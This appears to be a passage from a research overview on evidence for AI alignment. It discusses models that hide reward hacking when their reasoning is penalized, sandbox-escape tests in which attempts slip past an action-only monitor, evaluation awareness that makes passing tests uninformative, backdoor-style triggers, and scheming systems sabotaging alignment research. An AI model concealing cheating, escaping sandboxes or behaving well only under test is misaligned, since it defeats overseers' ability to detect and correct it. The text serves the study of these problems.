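Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26 percent, as the signs of them did. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80. Counting only the mentioned hacks would show a small improvement, and counting suspicious words would show a large one, even though the model was hacking more often.

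Both results fit Wentworth's prediction that training removes the faults people can see and favours those they overlook, although he was writing about human raters. They don't show that this effect always outweighs the benefit, since OpenAI's penalty did reduce cheating. In both cases the researchers noticed the concealment because they could judge the work without relying on the model's reasoning. The lesson was simple enough to act on, and Google now cites its accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But OpenAI had published its warning more than a year earlier, and a company can still use a method by mistake after learning that it is harmful.

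Not penalizing what models write in their reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. In some of Golechha's runs, models cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt, though the researchers hadn't penalized them for mentioning cheating. The researchers suspect the cause was a different penalty, for straying too far from the starting model, but they compared only a few runs. More capable models also need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

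AISI warned in May 2026 that oversight of AI systems was likely to become harder in such ways. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected. In this case, researchers did predict the problem before they measured it.

### Better scores and suspicious models

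The best evidence that developers can fix faults between releases comes from tests like Anthropic's, which puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the model can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. If the test measures what it is supposed to, Anthropic removed more than nine tenths of the problem within one family of models.

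AISI tested how well models could escape a simulated sandbox when researchers asked them to try. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused in 64 percent of rounds. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. If the model made an attempt whenever it didn't refuse, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all rounds. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

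Anthropic's test therefore suggests that Mythos 5.2 is much less inclined to leave a sandbox than Mythos 5 was, while AISI's suggests that it is better able to do so than earlier models. Both can be true, but together they mean that safety depends more on the model's inclinations, which are harder to test than its abilities. A model proves it can solve a problem by solving it, but one that behaves well during a test may do so either because it would behave well anywhere or because it has noticed that it is being tested.

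When a model notices that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in AISI's own testing, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

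The 96 percent is not evidence of bad intentions, since an honest model might well notice that it was in a test and say so. It also doesn't prove that suspicion caused the drop from 39 to 3.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox test, at 3.3 percent, though it apparently voiced suspicion less often. This is some reason to think that better training explains much of the improvement, unless Opus 5.5 had suspicions it didn't voice.

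There is a little direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Golechha and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat and added different opening lines to its instructions. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced its misaligned behaviour more than telling it to act ethically. In one of the tests, the model behaved well in every answer where it reasoned openly about being tested. But the team tested only two models, found small differences, and has little confidence in the result.

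Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. It gives the probability that a model is aligned after it passes a test, based on the probability beforehand and on how often aligned and misaligned models pass. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is aligned, and that aligned models pass the test 95 percent of the time. If misaligned models pass only 10 percent of the time, then after a pass

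P(aligned) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90.

The developer's confidence rises from 50 to about 90 percent. Now suppose that misaligned models usually recognise the test and behave well during it, so that they pass 90 percent of the time. Then

P(aligned) = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) ≈ 0.51.

The model scores the same as before, but the developer has learned almost nothing from it. Each further test of the same kind would add only a little. Ten passes in a row would raise the developer's confidence to about 63 percent if the tests were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next.

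Nobody knows how often misaligned models pass tests, because nobody has a representative sample of them. The pass rate can be high even when models don't recognize that they are being tested. The models that Dubiński's team trained on a mixture of insecure code and good conversations passed the standard questions almost every time because nothing in those questions resembled the code. Developers can try to lower the rate by making tests more realistic and varied, or by looking for signs of misalignment inside the model.

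A developer would still learn much more from one failure than from one pass. In the second invented case, aligned models fail 5 percent of the time and misaligned ones 10 percent, so a failed test would lower the developer's confidence that the model is aligned from 50 to about 33 percent. Anthropic could learn more from the 39 percent of scenarios in which Mythos 5 reached outside its sandbox than from the 97 percent in which Mythos 5.2 did not.

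## What theory-first alignment research has produced

A model can pass a test without being aligned, so developers need reasons to trust it that don't depend on its behaviour. A first-principles theory of how the model works could provide those reasons. Researchers have looked for such a theory for more than a decade, and we can judge their work by what they have found, as we do with experiments.

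### Agent foundations

MIRI's agent foundations programme was one of the earliest theory-first efforts. Its researchers studied mathematical models of idealised agents instead of particular AI systems. They asked how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, how it could trust a successor smarter than itself, and how confident it should be in a mathematical statement it hasn't had time to prove.

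Scott Garrabrant and colleagues answered a version of the last question in 2016 with a method called logical induction. It uses a hypothetical market where a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if someone proves the statement. Their algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, and they proved that these prices behave in many ways like sensible probabilities. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and it deals with beliefs about mathematics rather than an AI system's goals. Soares and colleagues had worked on a problem closer to alignment in 2015: how to design an agent that would neither resist being shut down nor try to cause its own shutdown. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

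By 2024 MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Companies had meanwhile built capable models without a theory of intelligence, so it was unclear where results about idealised agents would apply. The programme produced theorems and a clearer account of why shutdown is difficult, but no method for aligning an actual model.

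### Failures too rare to see

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to estimate how often a neural network will misbehave. Because running the network can't reveal very rare failures, the center aims to make this estimate by analysing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose a developer runs a model N times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N. With 95 percent confidence, the developer can rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/N when N is large, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take 3 billion clean trials.

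The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is false if the model recognises tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failures might be extremely rare in tests and then suddenly become common.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways of estimating how often small language models would produce a particular rare output. One was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the output and then corrects for the search, so that if it makes such inputs a thousand times more common, each counts for a thousandth as much. Another approach recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it to rarer cases. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance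 sampling did best. However, a search can't help if the model produces the output only in response to a signal that the search never finds.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's behaviour better than random sampling could. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how this might work. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds one time in a million. If they are independent, all three hold together one time in 10^18. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find this out, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in all. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If one hidden cause produced all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times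 higher.

The Center therefore wants methods that don't depend on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose the available theory suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. Until the Center had an explanation of why the network outputs 1, its estimate would be 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is almost 0. This makes sense for a model that might be behaving well only on the inputs people test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

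### An estimate without any trials

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple neural networks with random weights, as they are before training. They estimated each network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

As a simple example, suppose an artificial neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. The average of 100 random trials would typically differ from this by about 0.3.

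In a deeper network, each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and these no longer follow a bell curve or vary independently. Wu and colleagues track the neurons' average outputs, how pairs of neurons vary together, and similar measures for groups of three or four. These measures, called cumulants, describe how far the outputs depart from a bell curve. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking each further order of cumulants divides the squared error by roughly the number of neurons in a layer, so the method works best on wide networks.

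With 256 neurons in each layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked four orders of cumulants. The results for rare events matter more for safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sampling trials, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent, whereas plain sampling at such probabilities is worse than guessing zero.

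In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, theory helped shape the method. The researchers' analysis of the errors led them to add two corrections, and when they removed these, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider. They also needed a clear measure of success. According to the paper, they discovered the details that made the method accurate only because their goal was to beat sampling.

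A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't be deceptive. Training creates patterns that the present method would miss. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record these patterns as they form and pass them to the estimator as advice, but it doesn't yet know how. According to the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding and using such patterns. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one tiny network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

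Christiano, who returned in 2026 as executive director, gives the Center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He estimates that the Center's work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the plan fails, he thinks the Center has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

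Christiano sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wants an alternative ready. He doubts that watching these methods fail would help researchers find a better one. A model that hacks a website to get a higher score and a model that seizes power may differ only in ability, so researchers might learn nothing new from the later failure.

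### Why the laboratories prefer experiment

One argument against relying on theory is that long chains of reasoning go wrong without evidence to correct them. If an argument has twenty steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is only about 36 percent. An experiment halfway through can expose a mistake before anyone builds on it. Even sound reasoning can take a very long time to reach the right answer. Natural selection follows from a few facts about inheritance that farmers had known for millennia, yet nobody developed the theory until the nineteenth century. Steam engines also ran for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of them.

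Machine-checked proofs avoid the first problem, because a computer can verify every step. But mathematicians still have to work out which theorem would help and whether its assumptions hold for a real model. People who make this argument also want theory, but they want it developed from experiments on weaker models.

The companies that build the models work largely by trial and error. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that develops training methods and data for its Claude models, tests their behavior and builds safeguards around them. For some years Anthropic's interpretability team had a more theoretical aim, which was to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together.

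That has changed, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons, including recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking". The team also worries that models' written reasoning will reveal less in future. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

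Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions are evidence that full explanations are harder to get than the teams had hoped. They are weaker evidence against the Alignment Research Center's approach, which does not require people to understand the explanations. An explanation could be as large and hard to understand as the network itself, as long as an algorithm could use it to make accurate estimates.

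### The dispute over easy problems

Wentworth thinks researchers choose experiments for a worse reason, which is that experiments give quick results. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, he compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice studies how to make a model reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for other work. Bob studies debate, in which AI models argue in front of a judge. He soon has modest results to show, so he carries on and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on whatever gives quick results.

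The story explains how a field could drift towards easy problems, but it does not establish whether they are the wrong ones. Wentworth acknowledges this and refers readers elsewhere for that argument. One reply was that he had dismissed debate too confidently, because theoretical objections often apply only to the worst case. For example, nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest route for every possible set of cities, but fast methods exist for some kinds of map. Researchers who tried debate despite the objections found that more persuasive AI debaters led to more truthful answers.

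The Alignment Research Center has described the same weakness in its own approach. It used to reject an algorithm if it could think of any plausible way the algorithm would eventually fail. This let the center consider many ideas quickly, but it could also lead the center to miss methods that work because real models have some helpful structure. The reply to Wentworth is therefore a good reason to try debate, though success with today's models doesn't refute an objection about much more capable ones.

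In 2026 two AI safety researchers argued in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. The writer of one reply counted "probably a few hundred people", because he or she included work on supervising models, interpretability and how training shapes behaviour. The same writer considers the Center's work some of the most promising on the deeper difficulties, but thinks it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help.

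The two counts differ mainly on how much will carry over from current models, which is also the question that divided Yudkowsky and his critics. Another participant agreed that theory without experiments has a poor record, but still preferred research that probably won't work to an experiment on superintelligence that could kill everyone.

The first nuclear reactors show how theory can make dangerous experiments safer. Physicists needed to know how many further fissions each fission would cause on average. They couldn't calculate this from first principles, partly because it depended on traces of impurities, so they had to measure it. But they knew before any reactor ran that the chain reaction would grow exponentially if the number exceeded 1. At 0.99 the reaction dies away, while at 1.01 it grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations. Someone who had only watched reactors below that threshold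 might have seen nothing alarming. Physicists knew from theory what to measure and where the danger began, but alignment researchers don't yet have a comparable number.

### When AI does the research

AI agents are making both kinds of research easier. Anthropic has tested agents as alignment researchers on ten kinds of failure, including deception. The agents' best method for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. It also did well in a separate test of the model's behaviour over longer conversations, which is some evidence that the agents had not just improved a proxy.

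Carlsmith argues that alignment research is safest to automate when people can check its results. Some research has a clear score, such as how often a model cheats. Other experiments require more judgement, but researchers can test an interpretation by using it to predict what will happen next. They can also check mathematics formally. He worries most about conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether a safety plan makes sense. Often people can only think and argue about such questions, and experts still disagree about which existing work is good.

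Carlsmith hopes to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest of the research. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without requiring any major conceptual advance that people can't test. But the plan would be much less likely to work if the systems were already scheming, because they could sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas.

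Mathematical research avoids some of this danger, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author is trustworthy. In 2026 AI also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. That theorem is relevant to an example the Alignment Research Center uses to explain its methods, estimating what share of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. The Center's starting guess is half, as if even and odd were equally likely for each number. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the difference between the even and odd totals among the first N numbers grows barely faster than √N, much as it would if coin tosses decided each one.

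Mathematicians can use that result because they agree on what a prime factor is. The Center still has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants. It would also need a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are, and it has spent very little time on this recently. The function would have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. Otherwise, an AI system could give a flawless proof that a model scores highly, and that model might still deceive its users.
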